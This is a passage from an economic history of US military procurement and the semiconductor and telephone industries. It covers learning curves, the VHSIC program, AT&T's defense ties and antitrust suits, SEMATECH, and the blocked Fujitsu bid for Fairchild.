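The federal share of all semiconductors, including ordinary transistors, fell more slowly because civilian customers were already buying many of them. It rose from 38 percent in 1955 to a peak of 48 percent in 1960, fell to a low of 6 percent in 1973 and was back up to 12 percent in 1977. Federal purchases roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, from $258 million to $536 million, though inflation accounts for much of that. Total shipments grew from $542 million to about $4.6 billion over the same period.

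### Moving down the learning curve

Early orders mattered so much because of the learning curve, the tendency of production costs to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time a manufacturer's total output to date doubles. As a formula:

P = P₀ × (1 − r)^d, where d = log₂(Q ÷ Q₀)

P₀ is the cost per circuit when total output has reached Q₀, r is the fall in cost per doubling, and d is the number of doublings between Q₀ and the later total, Q. Tilton estimated that r was 20 to 30 percent for early semiconductor devices. Prices follow the same path if competition keeps profit margins fairly steady.

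Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) showed the average price of an integrated circuit falling from $20 in 1963 to a projected $1 in 1970. If the price fell 25 percent with each doubling of output, one doubling would cut it from $20 to $15, and a second would cut it to $11.25. Ten doublings, which multiply output about a thousand times, would bring it to $1.13, close to the magazine's forecast. The result depends heavily on the percentage chosen. After ten doublings the price would be $2.15 at 20 percent and about 56 cents at 30 percent.

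The magazine's prices can be compared with Tilton's shipments. If the average price fell at a steady rate along the projected path, it would have been about $2.35 in 1968. Manufacturers would then have shipped a total of about 0.9 million circuits by the end of 1963 and 236 million by the end of 1968. Total shipments would have doubled eight times, with the price falling by a little over 23 percent each time, which is within Tilton's range. This check is rough because most of the price series was a forecast.

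Costs fell largely because manufacturers learned to waste fewer chips. In typical figures that Slomovic gives for a later period, about 9 percent of a new product's chips survive every stage of production and testing, compared with 26 percent for a mature product. That improvement gives a factory almost three times as many good chips from the same wafers. Manufacturers also cut costs by using larger wafers and moving assembly to low-wage countries.

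The formula also explains why the government's influence faded while its spending grew. If a firm that has made 1,000 circuits wins an order for 200,000 more, its cumulative output doubles almost eight times, which cuts its cost per circuit by nearly 90 percent if r is 25 percent. The same order adds only 2 percent to the output of a firm that has already made 10 million. Federal buyers paid for about $111 million of the $140 million of integrated circuits shipped between 1962 and 1965, when doubling output took the fewest additional circuits. By May 1964, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) was asking whether a price war had broken out, although few civilian customers had started buying.

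A learning curve can't prove that the orders caused the whole fall in prices, because engineers were improving their designs at the same time and lower prices brought in more orders. Slomovic considers the possibility that government intervention only brought the industry about a few years early, since telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed something similar. But new technical capabilities led to new uses, which led to further advances, and she doubts that anyone can separate the government's contribution from the rest.

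### Premium prices, progress payments and second sources

The military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did in the middle and late 1950s. It had stricter requirements and badly needed something better than vacuum tubes. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. The high initial prices gave firms a reason to invest before they knew how to produce cheaply.

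Because of these premiums, the federal share of sales overstates the share of devices the government bought. In 1959 the government accounted for 45 percent of semiconductor sales by value. If all federal buyers paid twice the civilian price, they received about 29 percent of the devices. Civilian customers may therefore have contributed more to the manufacturers' early learning than the dollar figures suggest.

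Progress payments, which a customer makes as work proceeds rather than on delivery, were especially useful to small firms. A young company had to pay engineers and equip a factory long before it had anything to ship. With progress payments, the government bore some of the cost and part of the risk that the product would never work. Military engineers also told suppliers in detail how their parts performed, which helped the suppliers find and fix faults.

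The military also demanded a second source for important parts. A missile program that relied on one company's circuit could stall if that company had production problems or left the business. Suppliers therefore had to share their designs with another American firm, along with enough knowledge of the manufacturing process for its copies to match the originals.

Although second sourcing required an inventor to teach a competitor, Slomovic reports that firms generally found it beneficial. A new firm with a clever product could recruit a large, established company as its second source, which made customers less afraid to depend on the product. The new firm could also earn money by making another firm's circuit while it built a market for its own. Second sourcing spread manufacturing knowledge through the industry, as did the cheap patent licenses that AT&T had to offer under its 1956 consent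 decree.

European defense ministries mostly bought from their established suppliers. Mowery also cites the economist Franco Malerba, who found that American support was larger and aimed more at development, while European contracts put more money into research at government and university laboratories. Britain was cutting its missile programs just as the United States was expanding its own. These differences fit the view that early orders helped American firms, but Europe and the United States differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

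### The transistor's late disclosure

None of this would have built a civilian industry if the military had kept semiconductors secret, as Bell Labs feared it might do with the transistor. According to Slomovic, Bell Labs told the military about the device only one week before announcing it publicly in the summer of 1948. It could wait that long only because the government had not paid for the research.

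Mowery describes a conversation at Bell Labs' private demonstration of the transistor to military researchers. William Shockley, one of the inventors, asked Harold Zahl of the Army Signal Corps whether a rival group at Purdue University had already found the same effect and had it classified as top secret. Zahl said no, though he thought Purdue was probably only six months behind. The Signal Corps was paying for most of Purdue's germanium research, so the Army would have had a much stronger claim to control the transistor if Purdue had invented it.

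The military helped to spread transistor technology instead of classifying it. It offered Bell Labs a contract to speed up development. In September 1951 Bell Labs held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The armed forces wanted many companies to be able to supply them, so those companies needed to know how transistors worked.

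### VHSIC and the loss of buying power

By 1978 commercial customers bought more than 90 percent of integrated circuits. Manufacturers designed chips for these customers, and many had lost interest in military work, which involved small, unpredictable orders, elaborate testing and a promise to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) estimates that by 1980 many military systems used chips at least ten years behind those on the commercial market.

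The Defense Department organized the VHSIC program in 1978 and 1979 and began awarding contracts in March 1980. The program aimed to give the military chips that were as advanced as commercial ones and could also withstand radiation and extreme temperatures. The first generation of chips was to have features 1.25 microns across (a micron is a millionth of a meter), and the second 0.5 microns. The department preferred to give the main contracts to companies that built military electronics, because they seemed more likely to use the results, and it encouraged them to work with chipmakers. Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse won contracts for the first generation.

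The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, examined VHSIC when it was already behind schedule. In 1981 the department had expected to spend $339 million. GAO (1985) reported a new estimate of $781 million, and the final cost was about $918 million. Most of the increase up to 1985 came from a 1982 decision to also fund manufacturing improvements ($192 million) and efforts to persuade weapons designers to try the chips ($148 million).

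Fewer than 2 percent of the first VHSIC chips were expected to work, and each working chip would cost about $5,000. The Defense Department wanted to cut that to $500 by 1987 with manufacturing subsidies, and predicted that without them the price would fall only to $1,500. If those forecasts were right, the subsidies would save $1,000 per chip, and the government would have to buy 192,000 chips to recover the $192 million it spent on them. By the end of 1987 the contractors had made just over 100,000. In the 1960s large orders had paid for manufacturers to learn to make chips more cheaply, but the department was now subsidizing that learning in the hope that orders would follow.

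When the department offered to subsidize the use of VHSIC chips, the armed services nominated more than 100 weapons and other systems, but only a few developers committed to using the chips without a subsidy. In 1988 Slomovic found only one system, the F-111D aircraft, receiving new circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Managers of weapons programs didn't want to risk their budgets and schedules on expensive, untried parts. Slomovic suggests that the government had become less willing to take technical risks than it was during Apollo, because failures brought cost overruns and bad publicity.

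By 1990, Leonard Weisberg, VHSIC's initial architect, had counted more than 40 programs that were using it or designing it into future products. He estimated that advanced military chips had arrived three to five years early. Weisberg was by then a vice president of Honeywell, a major contractor, so his estimate isn't neutral. VHSIC also produced VHDL, a computer language for describing chip designs that became an industry standard. Mowery still judges that the program failed to meet its objectives. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), a Defense Department committee, found that VHSIC had absorbed virtually all of the department's research money for silicon chips in the 1980s.

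Security rules made the program less attractive to commercial firms. Congress directed that VHSIC technology fall under the export rules for weapons where applicable, although most chips with civilian uses came under looser Commerce Department rules. In 1984 some defense officials wanted to classify the whole program. The research office objected that this would raise costs and create problems for the companies. A compromise in 1986 left the information unclassified but imposed controls similar to those for classified material. By 1990 the program office saw no need for special controls, partly because Europe and Asia had comparable technology.

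The contractors wanted to sell VHSIC technology commercially and keep it from their competitors. The Defense Department wanted to limit commercial sales and share the technology widely among defense contractors. IBM protected itself by combining VHSIC with technology it already owned, which the department could not force it to share.

Intel, which had invented the microprocessor, refused from the beginning to take part. Slomovic reports that Intel and the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices worried about severe security restrictions. Intel paid for its own development instead, and in 1988 it was about to introduce the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. In 1962 a chipmaker that turned down the government would have had almost nobody else to sell to. Intel could refuse because it had other customers, as the leading AI firms do now.

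## How defense work helped the Bell System resist breakup

AT&T had a telephone monopoly and, like Intel, could have survived without military customers. It still took on defense work for decades, some of it for no profit. In return it gained a powerful ally in the Defense Department, which tried to keep the company whole when the Justice Department sued to break up the Bell System in 1949 and again in 1974. AT&T came out of the first suit intact but agreed in the second to give up its local telephone companies.

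### Missiles, radar and leased lines

Western Electric and Bell Labs supplied radar during the Second World War and later worked on the Army's Nike antiaircraft missiles. Western Electric also worked on SAGE. The Defense Department paid for about a quarter of Bell Labs' transistor research in the 1950s, although most of its research overall was civilian.

The armed forces also depended on the ordinary telephone network. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered faster communications with American commanders around the world. Federal policy favored leasing lines over building them, so most of the resulting command network ran over commercial circuits. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) reports that the Bell System carried 83 percent of the country's long-distance calls. Bolling, an Army colonel who had spent much of his career in military communications,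 explains that from 1968 the Defense Communications Agency preferred to lease each long-distance circuit from a single carrier, which engineered and maintained the whole path. AT&T was that carrier for the Strategic Air Command, which controlled nuclear bombers and missiles, so the command had only one company to call if a line to a bomber base failed.

### Sandia

Sandia began in 1945 as a branch of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, assembling atomic bombs near Albuquerque, New Mexico. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, learned from inspections in 1946 and 1947 that the large stockpile of ready bombs he had expected did not exist. The commission wanted a bomb that soldiers could use in the field and a factory could produce. The University of California, which managed Los Alamos, thought a university should not make weapons in peacetime and asked to give up Sandia.

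The government took advice from Bell executives about the job before giving it to AT&T. Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, a history published by Sandia itself, reports that the commission and the military asked Mervin Kelly, executive vice president of Bell Labs, to study the problem. Kelly's study supported industrial management, and in May 1949 Lilienthal and military representatives recommended AT&T. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Labs, already sat on the commission's main advisory committee.

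In 1918 the government had taken over the telephone network. This time President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, and called the job an opportunity "to render an exceptional service in the national interest." Wilson pointed out that the commission wanted AT&T because Western Electric and Bell Labs worked so closely together, while the Justice Department, which had sued AT&T four months before Truman's letter, was asking a court to separate them. He also wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T.

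Justice Department officials told the commission that they saw no antitrust reason to avoid AT&T. Lilienthal then raised the matter with Truman and reported back. According to Leroy Wilson's memo, Lilienthal hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the suit. The memo is poor evidence of a bargain because it is one man's account of a hint, and Lilienthal did not control the case. The department later refused AT&T's request to postpone the suit, but did little with it until 1951.

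Furman doubts that AT&T took on Sandia mainly to improve its position in court, and points to the company's long record of public service. But Sandia published his history, so he had reason to be generous. AT&T's refusal of a fee doesn't settle the question either, because a company that wanted goodwill would also have refused one. Leroy Wilson also wanted AT&T to work without profit so that it would not be accused of war profiteering, as the chemical company DuPont had been in the 1920s.

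The government owned Sandia's buildings and furnishings, and Sandia Corporation, a Western Electric subsidiary, ran the laboratory. Western Electric gave the subsidiary $1,000 in capital, the legal minimum, which went into savings bonds. When a US marshal came to the laboratory on legal business in 1979, the staff showed him a box that held the corporation's entire assets. Only 14 of the 1,742 employees came from the Bell System when AT&T took over in November 1949, but the Bell companies supplied the top management. By 1988, seven presidents had come from Bell Labs and two from Western Electric.

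The contract protected AT&T from nearly all financial risk:

- The commission reimbursed all costs and paid no profit or fee. The only exception was for willful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's senior officers.
- The commission took responsibility for injuries and damage to outsiders, even if the contractor had been negligent.
- The contract required "good industrial practice" instead of listing permitted costs in detail.
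- The commission decided who could patent Sandia's inventions, and AT&T received a nonexclusive license to the government's patents from the laboratory.
- AT&T could not sell Sandia anything except communications equipment, a restriction that lasted until 1983.

General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, had wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that he could criticize its work and hold it accountable for its blunders. AT&T declined the fee and so also avoided that form of control. It ran Sandia until 1993.

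### The suit of 1949

The Justice Department filed its first suit on January 14, 1949, accusing AT&T and Western Electric of monopolizing telephone equipment. Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had little chance of selling to them. The government asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric, end the exclusive dealings between the two, and license its patents to everyone on equal terms. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric), the government also wanted to split Western Electric into three competing companies. The suit was largely the personal project of Holmes Baldridge, a Justice Department lawyer who had worked on an investigation of AT&T in the 1930s.

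The evidence that Western Electric overcharged was mixed. California's utility regulator had just found that Western Electric's prices were 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers. This favors AT&T, but the independents sold to a small part of the market and may not have been able to produce on the same scale.

Most of what is known about AT&T's lobbying comes from a House subcommittee that investigated the settlement and reported in 1959. Harold Greene, the federal judge in the second suit, retold the story in his 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. The Justice Department refused to give the subcommittee its files. The Defense Department supplied documents, but it also gave AT&T copies a day after the company asked for them.

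On February 28, 1952, during the Korean War, Kelly, who had written the Sandia study and was now president of Bell Labs, met Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to seek his help in getting the suit suspended until the war was over. AT&T's lawyer made the same request to the attorney general that day, arguing that the case was taking key executives away from defense projects. On March 20, Lovett wrote to the attorney general to ask for an indefinite postponement, but the attorney general refused. The subcommittee found that neither Lovett nor anyone else at the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would slow the war effort, or whether the people working on defense projects would be needed to prepare for it.

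AT&T tried again when the Eisenhower administration took office in 1953. On June 27 its general counsel, T. B. Price, met the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a resort in West Virginia. According to Price's memo, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T could find some practices to give up without really hurting its business.

That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to write a memorandum explaining why the department should want the suit to end. AT&T delivered it in early July, worded as if the Defense Department had written it. A week later Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson, no relation to the AT&T president, sent the attorney general a letter that matched the memorandum except for two minor changes. The letter said that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would break up an organization that critical defense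 projects depended on, and that this would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation."

### The decree of 1956

The two sides reached an agreement in December 1955, and a federal judge in New Jersey approved the consent decree on January 24, 1956. The transcript of the hearing is six pages long. AT&T kept Western Electric and its share of Bell Labs. In exchange it accepted three restrictions:

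- AT&T could not enter any business other than regulated communications services, although it could still work for the government.
- Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used, apart from its government work.
- The Bell companies had to license their patents to any applicant who paid a reasonable royalty and made its own patents available to Bell.

The exception for government work let AT&T keep its missile contracts and Sandia. It also left defense as one of the few fields outside the telephone business where the company could still grow.

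The patent terms were the government's main gain. Business Week reported at the time that the Justice Department had given up on splitting Western Electric in exchange for them. History of Computer Communications reasonably questions whether they changed much, since AT&T already licensed its patents freely and had actively spread transistor technology. But the decree made licensing a legal duty, whereas AT&T could have reversed its own policy. It also kept Western Electric from selling transistors on the open market, so companies that licensed the technology didn't have to compete with its inventor for civilian customers.

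A patent license is worth less if the inventor withholds the practical knowledge of how to make the product. The judge's only substantive question at the hearing was whether licensees would get a general explanation of this know-how as well as drawings and specifications. The government's lawyer said they would. AT&T's lawyer said nothing, although AT&T interpreted the decree differently. The subcommittee's chairman later told him that his silence was close to deceiving the court.

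Thomas Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division when it filed the second suit, calls the decree "profoundly anticompetitive" in *The AT&T Case* (2009) because it kept AT&T out of the computer business. He wonders whether the government would have needed to sue IBM for monopoly in 1969 if AT&T had been free to compete with it. The decree probably helped other companies use Bell's inventions, but it protected computer makers from one of the few companies large enough to challenge IBM. It also did nothing to open the telephone equipment market, which was the subject of the original complaint.

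### How much was the Defense Department's doing?

Greene wrote in his 1981 ruling in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* that the first suit ended at least partly because of defense considerations. "Partly" is about right. About two weeks before Charles Wilson's letter, Brownell told Price that he wanted to get rid of the case, so the letter did not change his mind. But AT&T had been lobbying the Justice and Defense Departments since the beginning of the year, and Brownell may already have known what the Defense Department wanted.

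The new administration had other reasons to settle. Stanley Barnes, the head of its antitrust division, inherited 144 active cases and wanted to quickly resolve as many as he could. One of them was the suit against IBM, which also ended in 1956. Any harm to AT&T's service, or to its hundreds of thousands of employees and shareholders, would also have been a political problem.

The Justice Department also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, whether AT&T needed to sell Western Electric. When AT&T learned of the request, it contacted each commissioner individually. The FCC answered that the sale was not essential. Its staff lawyer Bernard Strassburg had drafted a more cautious reply, but the commissioners cut two paragraphs from it. In one, he wrote that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as they would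 be in a competitive market. In the other, he pointed out that the agency's powers depended on its resources, implying that it had too few.

That answer gave the Justice Department a reason other than defense to settle. If regulation could keep equipment prices fair, there was less need to break up the company. Had Strassburg's paragraphs been left in, the answer would have suggested that nobody in the government could tell whether regulation was working. Kauper recalls that by the early 1970s, FCC commissioners and staff were telling him privately that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that only its own employees fully understood it.

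Lovett made his request in 1952, during a war, when the national security argument was strongest, and the attorney general still turned him down. Charles Wilson made a similar argument to an attorney general who already wanted to settle. The Defense Department could apparently give the Justice Department a respectable reason to drop a demand, but could not force it to do so.

### A second suit and a Defense Department study

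In the 1960s and 1970s, new companies wanted to connect their own equipment and long-distance lines to the Bell network, but AT&T resisted. One of the new companies, MCI, sent long-distance calls by microwave radio but could not reach most customers without going through Bell's local companies. On November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolizing both telephone service and equipment, and again asked for a breakup. The trial began in January 1981, just before Ronald Reagan became president.

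On February 21, the new defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the attorney general asking the Justice Department not to accept any breakup that would disrupt the lines used to command nuclear weapons. He soon told a Senate committee that he had urged the department to drop the suit. His deputy, Frank Carlucci, put that request in writing on April 8. But William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, told reporters that he intended to continue the suit and "litigate it to the eyeballs."

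The Defense Department then argued, in a study of a possible breakup dated June 30, 1981, that the telephone network worked well in emergencies because one company planned, built and repaired it. If separate companies ran local and long-distance service, the department predicted, repairs and new connections would be slower, and the companies would have less reason to plan together and would eventually almost stop doing so. It warned of a "lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on the network and said no contract could make up for the loss.

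AT&T offered the study as evidence in its defense. Because the government was the plaintiff, AT&T could present it as an admission by its opponent. Greene held a hearing in August to find out who had written the study.

Greene found that AT&T's employees had not drafted the study but had contributed a great deal to it. They met with its authors at least three times and gave them a box of materials. They provided technical information and their opinions on what various kinds of breakup would do. AT&T was the only company to review the draft. The authors had not sought out any company that favored a breakup, although they later met with several firms that asked for meetings.

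Greene concluded that the study's technical parts came almost entirely from AT&T and that nobody had verified them. The agency that wrote the study seemed to have no one who could. Its general counsel testified that the agency had no information about how Bell planned its network. One of his assistants, also a lawyer, claimed to have the necessary expertise. More senior officials made no serious effort to check the study before it went to the defense secretary and the president.

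Greene considered excluding the study because a company can hardly present its own claims as the government's admission. He admitted it because the Defense Department had opposed a breakup since at least 1956 and would have said so without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. He did not blame AT&T for answering the department's questions, but he found that the defense officials had acted improperly by helping AT&T in the government's lawsuit against it.

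### Borrowed expertise

In 1952, 1953 and 1981, the Defense Department adopted AT&T's argument without checking it, so the argument carried the military's authority when it reached the Justice Department or a court. A government that relies on a company for technical knowledge may also adopt the company's belief that nobody could replace it.

Defense work can help a company resist breakup without bribery or bad faith. Suppose an agency leases its most important lines from one company and has no engineers who understand the whole network. When somebody proposes breaking up the company, the agency needs to know what would go wrong, and the company's own engineers are best able to answer. They sincerely think the system works because it is unified. The agency could lose good service in a breakup and doesn't bear what monopoly prices cost everybody else, so it has little reason to look for a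 second opinion.

Greene's ruling also shows the limits of this explanation. The Defense Department already knew that dealing with one supplier was convenient. It formed its general view itself and took only the supporting details from AT&T. Those details may have been correct, but nobody in the government could confirm this, which made the study much less useful to Greene in deciding the case.

Many witnesses at the trial, including people with close ties to the Defense Department, testified that the department and its allied agencies had come to rely more on their own systems and on AT&T's competitors. Greene criticized the department's later comments for ignoring this testimony. Bolling's account of how much the military still leased doesn't necessarily contradict the testimony, since the department could have been diversifying while still depending heavily on AT&T.

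### Why the breakup went ahead

In 1981 the Defense Department had more support within the government than in 1952. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige also wanted the suit dropped, and a cabinet task force that excluded the Justice Department recommended that Reagan dismiss it. Kauper thinks most of the cabinet, and probably the president, agreed.

Much depended on who was in charge of the case. Attorney General William French Smith and his deputy both had past ties to AT&T and had to stay out of it. Kauper, who filed the suit, believes Smith would otherwise have ended it. AT&T's connections therefore left the decision to Baxter, who refused to give way. James Baker, the White House chief of staff, worried about how it would look if the president personally stopped an antitrust case less than a decade after Watergate. Kauper's account is a personal recollection and is generous to Baxter,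 but he readily admits how much was luck.

On September 11, 1981, Greene rejected AT&T's request to dismiss the case. AT&T had not finished presenting its defense, but he wrote that the government's evidence showed that the Bell System had violated antitrust law. The ruling made it much harder for the government to justify dropping the suit and gave AT&T good reason to expect to lose.

AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement on January 8, 1982. AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The settlement also ended the 1956 restrictions, so AT&T could now sell computers.

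The settlement preserved the combination of factory and laboratory that Charles Wilson's letter had defended in 1953. But it separated local from long-distance service, which the 1981 study had warned against. Over three decades the Defense Department's main concern had shifted from AT&T's weapons work to its network. AT&T's monopoly did the most harm to competitors through that network, so any effective remedy was likely to conflict with what the military wanted.

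### Security without a single telephone company

The Defense Department could not stop the breakup, but it influenced the terms. Two days before the announcement, AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, assured Weinberger that the settlement would provide for national security. The settlement required the local companies to set up a "single point of contact" for national security and emergencies. The requirement was vague, and the Defense Department complained that the new office had no guaranteed staff, budget or authority. Greene agreed that these concerns were legitimate and told AT&T to address them in its reorganization plan.

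According to Bolling, AT&T grouped the 22 local companies under seven regional ones, which would jointly own a central organization of almost 9,000 people. A small group within it would handle government communications. This group would run a round-the-clock alert center, linked to a similar center at each local company, and would coordinate emergency plans and technical standards. Contracts would authorize it to send the local companies' staff and equipment where they were needed in a crisis, and would prevent the regional companies from withdrawing its funding. After the Defense Department asked for changes, AT&T clarified the group's authority over the local companies and let it order them to take part in exercises.

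The government found other ways to coordinate the companies. In September 1982 the White House announced a committee of 30 chief executives from the telephone, computer and information industries to advise the president on emergency communications. The committee gave the Defense Department a way to talk to the whole industry at once, including AT&T's competitors. The department had less success in Congress, where a bill that would have let the president order companies to provide essential communications died in 1982.

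The military's fears about divided responsibility had some basis. In January 1983, a year before the breakup, an FCC ruling forced AT&T to sell new telephone equipment through a separate subsidiary. By June the director of the Defense Communications Agency was reporting late deliveries, slower repairs, higher prices and confusion over who was supposed to install what. He said military communicators were having an "extremely difficult time" getting what they needed. These problems arose in the first few months and concerned equipment more than the long-distance network, but the complaints came from users of the new system rather than from AT&T.

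Bolling expected more trouble after the breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. Companies that shared buildings and equipment would develop different priorities, and the experienced Bell employees who had made the old system work would retire. The government would have to hire people to do planning that AT&T had done for it. He still thought competition might eventually give the military better communications than it had ever had.

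AT&T's competitors were more worried that the central organization would be too strong. It would cost about $700 million a year, and critics feared AT&T would use it to keep control of the local companies. A. G. W. Biddle, who headed a computer and communications trade association, wanted Greene to limit it to work that national defense and emergencies required. According to the 1981 study, no contract could replace a unified Bell System. But the government was now relying on contracts to do much of that job.

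## SEMATECH and the fear of depending on foreign chips

In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing sales to Japanese companies, which worried the Defense Department more than Intel's refusal to join the VHSIC program. The department bought too few chips to keep the American companies in business. Some officials who had once paid for better chips to put in weapons now wanted to pay to preserve an American chip industry.

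### The Defense Science Board's warning

The best-known version of the argument is in the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987). Norman Augustine led the Pentagon advisory board's task force, which spent about ten months on the subject and questioned some 50 expert witnesses. It reported that the Defense Department bought less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors by value and about 3 percent by quantity.

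The task force reasoned that American forces relied on better weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger numbers. Those weapons needed better electronics, and therefore the best chips. Companies learned to make the best chips by making ordinary ones in enormous quantities, and only commercial customers would buy that many. American firms were losing those customers to Japan, so the leading technology would soon be abroad and American weapons would depend on it.

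The task force's main evidence was the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. In slightly over a decade, American companies that sold chips to others had gone from nearly all of that market to less than 5 percent. Their share of all integrated circuits fell from almost 60 percent in 1975 to an estimated 45 percent or a little less in 1986, while Japan's rose from 20 percent to slightly more than 45 percent. These figures leave out companies such as IBM and AT&T that made chips for their own products. With them included, the United States still led in 1986, 50 percent to 39 percent. The task force had a reason to exclude these companies, since they sold few chips to defense contractors, but doing so made the American position look weaker.

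The evidence about weapons was thinner. The task force could not easily tell how many foreign chips were already in use, though it thought that "up to several tens of percent" of the chips in the newest systems were made, or packaged and tested, abroad. It did not consider this a critical problem as long as American firms could replace the foreign parts in time. The danger was that they would lose that ability, which depended on whether a country that stopped making DRAMs would also fall behind in other chips.

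The task force proposed a manufacturing institute owned by American companies. The members would contribute about $250 million at the start, and the Defense Department would pay about $200 million a year for five years and receive some of the chips. In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, McCarten agreed that dependence on foreign electronics was dangerous but thought the Pentagon was the wrong agency to rescue the industry.

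The Congressional Budget Office examined the industry's own version of the plan, SEMATECH, in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987). Webre pointed out that if the military only needed a safe supply of particular chips, it could pay for factories dedicated to them. Those factories would be little help if the country lost the knowledge to design the next generation of chips. SEMATECH might preserve that knowledge, but it could not make military orders profitable enough for chipmakers to want them.

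Webre thought the economic benefits would be larger and more direct. A company that improves its manufacturing methods has trouble keeping rivals from copying them, so it may spend too little on manufacturing research. Federal agencies already spent $400 million to $500 million a year on semiconductor research, but mostly on purely military work or work that was far from commercial use. SEMATECH's planned $250 million a year would raise American research spending on commercial chip manufacturing by about a third.

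### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

While the task force was finishing its work, the government was arguing about a Japanese company's plan to buy an American chipmaker. On October 23, 1986, the computer maker Fujitsu announced that it would buy control of Fairchild, where Robert Noyce had worked out how to make integrated circuits in quantity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), Fairchild was losing money, and its president, Donald Brooks, had approached Fujitsu because he feared that Fairchild's owner, the French-controlled oil-services company Schlumberger, might break it up or close it. Washington had not opposed Schlumberger's purchase of Fairchild in 1979.

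Fairchild made 35 to 45 percent of its sales to defense contractors, but it did not work directly on classified projects and was not any contractor's only source of technology. Pentagon lawyers looked for a way to block the company's sale and found that the government could do so only in extreme cases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials from several departments, could investigate the purchase but not stop it.

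Officials disagreed about whether the sale to Fujitsu should go ahead. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige, trade negotiators and Stephen Bryen, a deputy undersecretary of defense, opposed it. Baldrige objected that Japanese companies had weakened the American industry by selling chips below cost and were now buying the companies they had hurt. The Treasury and State Departments and the White House economists wanted to keep the country open to foreign investors. Another group at the Pentagon, led by Richard Armitage, thought Fujitsu might bring the American military new technology.

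Bryen's most specific argument concerned Cray, the leading maker of supercomputers. Cray bought a fast type of chip from both Fujitsu and Fairchild, so the sale would have merged two of its suppliers. Fujitsu also built supercomputers, and the National Security Agency, which relied on Cray's machines, worried that Fujitsu would withhold chips and keep future improvements for itself. It was reasonable to worry about losing a second supplier, but the concern applied to one kind of chip and hardly justified treating all of Fairchild as essential to national security.

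Opponents of the sale used the Justice Department's antitrust review to gain time. When the review was due to end in mid-December, the department demanded more data, which would take the companies months to assemble. One leading opponent later admitted to the newspaper that his side had done everything it legally could to delay the sale, and he doubted there had ever been an antitrust problem. A Justice Department official denied that the demand was meant to hold up the sale. Defense officials had tried to stop antitrust enforcement on security grounds in the AT&T cases, but this time officials who had security objections and no law to support them got what they wanted through an antitrust procedure.

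Baldrige publicly attacked the sale in March 1987, and Fujitsu withdrew within days, on March 16. An American rival, National Semiconductor, then agreed to buy Fairchild for $122 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*, the government cleared that purchase in a month. Fujitsu had offered an estimated $200 million for 80 percent of Fairchild, which valued the whole company at about $250 million, roughly twice what National Semiconductor paid. National Semiconductor's president, Charles Sporck, had publicly criticized Fujitsu's bid. The government's intervention clearly benefited his company, but its benefit to national security is much harder to identify.

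In 1988, Congress gave the president a formal power to stop such purchases. Jackson (2013), in *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*, explains that the president may block a foreign takeover that threatens to impair national security, but must first have "credible evidence" of the threat and conclude that other laws are inadequate. An early draft of the law also covered threats to "essential commerce." The Reagan administration objected that this would turn a military test into an economic one, and Congress removed the phrase.

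Congress put the new power in the Defense Production Act, and President Reagan gave CFIUS the job of reviewing purchases. Under the Treasury's 1991 rules, companies didn't have to notify the committee of a sale. But if they didn't, the president could at any later time order the buyer to sell the company, so most companies notified the committee.

### The chip agreement with Japan

The United States was also trying to restrain Japanese chipmakers through trade policy. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from dumping chips (selling them abroad below cost) and to help foreign companies win 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes how American chipmakers obtained this unusual degree of government help. Irwin is skeptical of government-fixed market shares, and had worked for the White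 House Council of Economic Advisers, which wanted to let the Fairchild sale go ahead.

On March 27, 1987, eleven days after Fujitsu withdrew, Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports because he judged that Japan had broken the agreement. It was the first such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, about a year late.

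The rules against dumping hurt American companies that bought chips. DRAM prices rose sharply in the United States in 1988, though partly because demand for computers had recovered. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer makers organized against the rules, and the two governments dropped them when they renegotiated the agreement in 1991.

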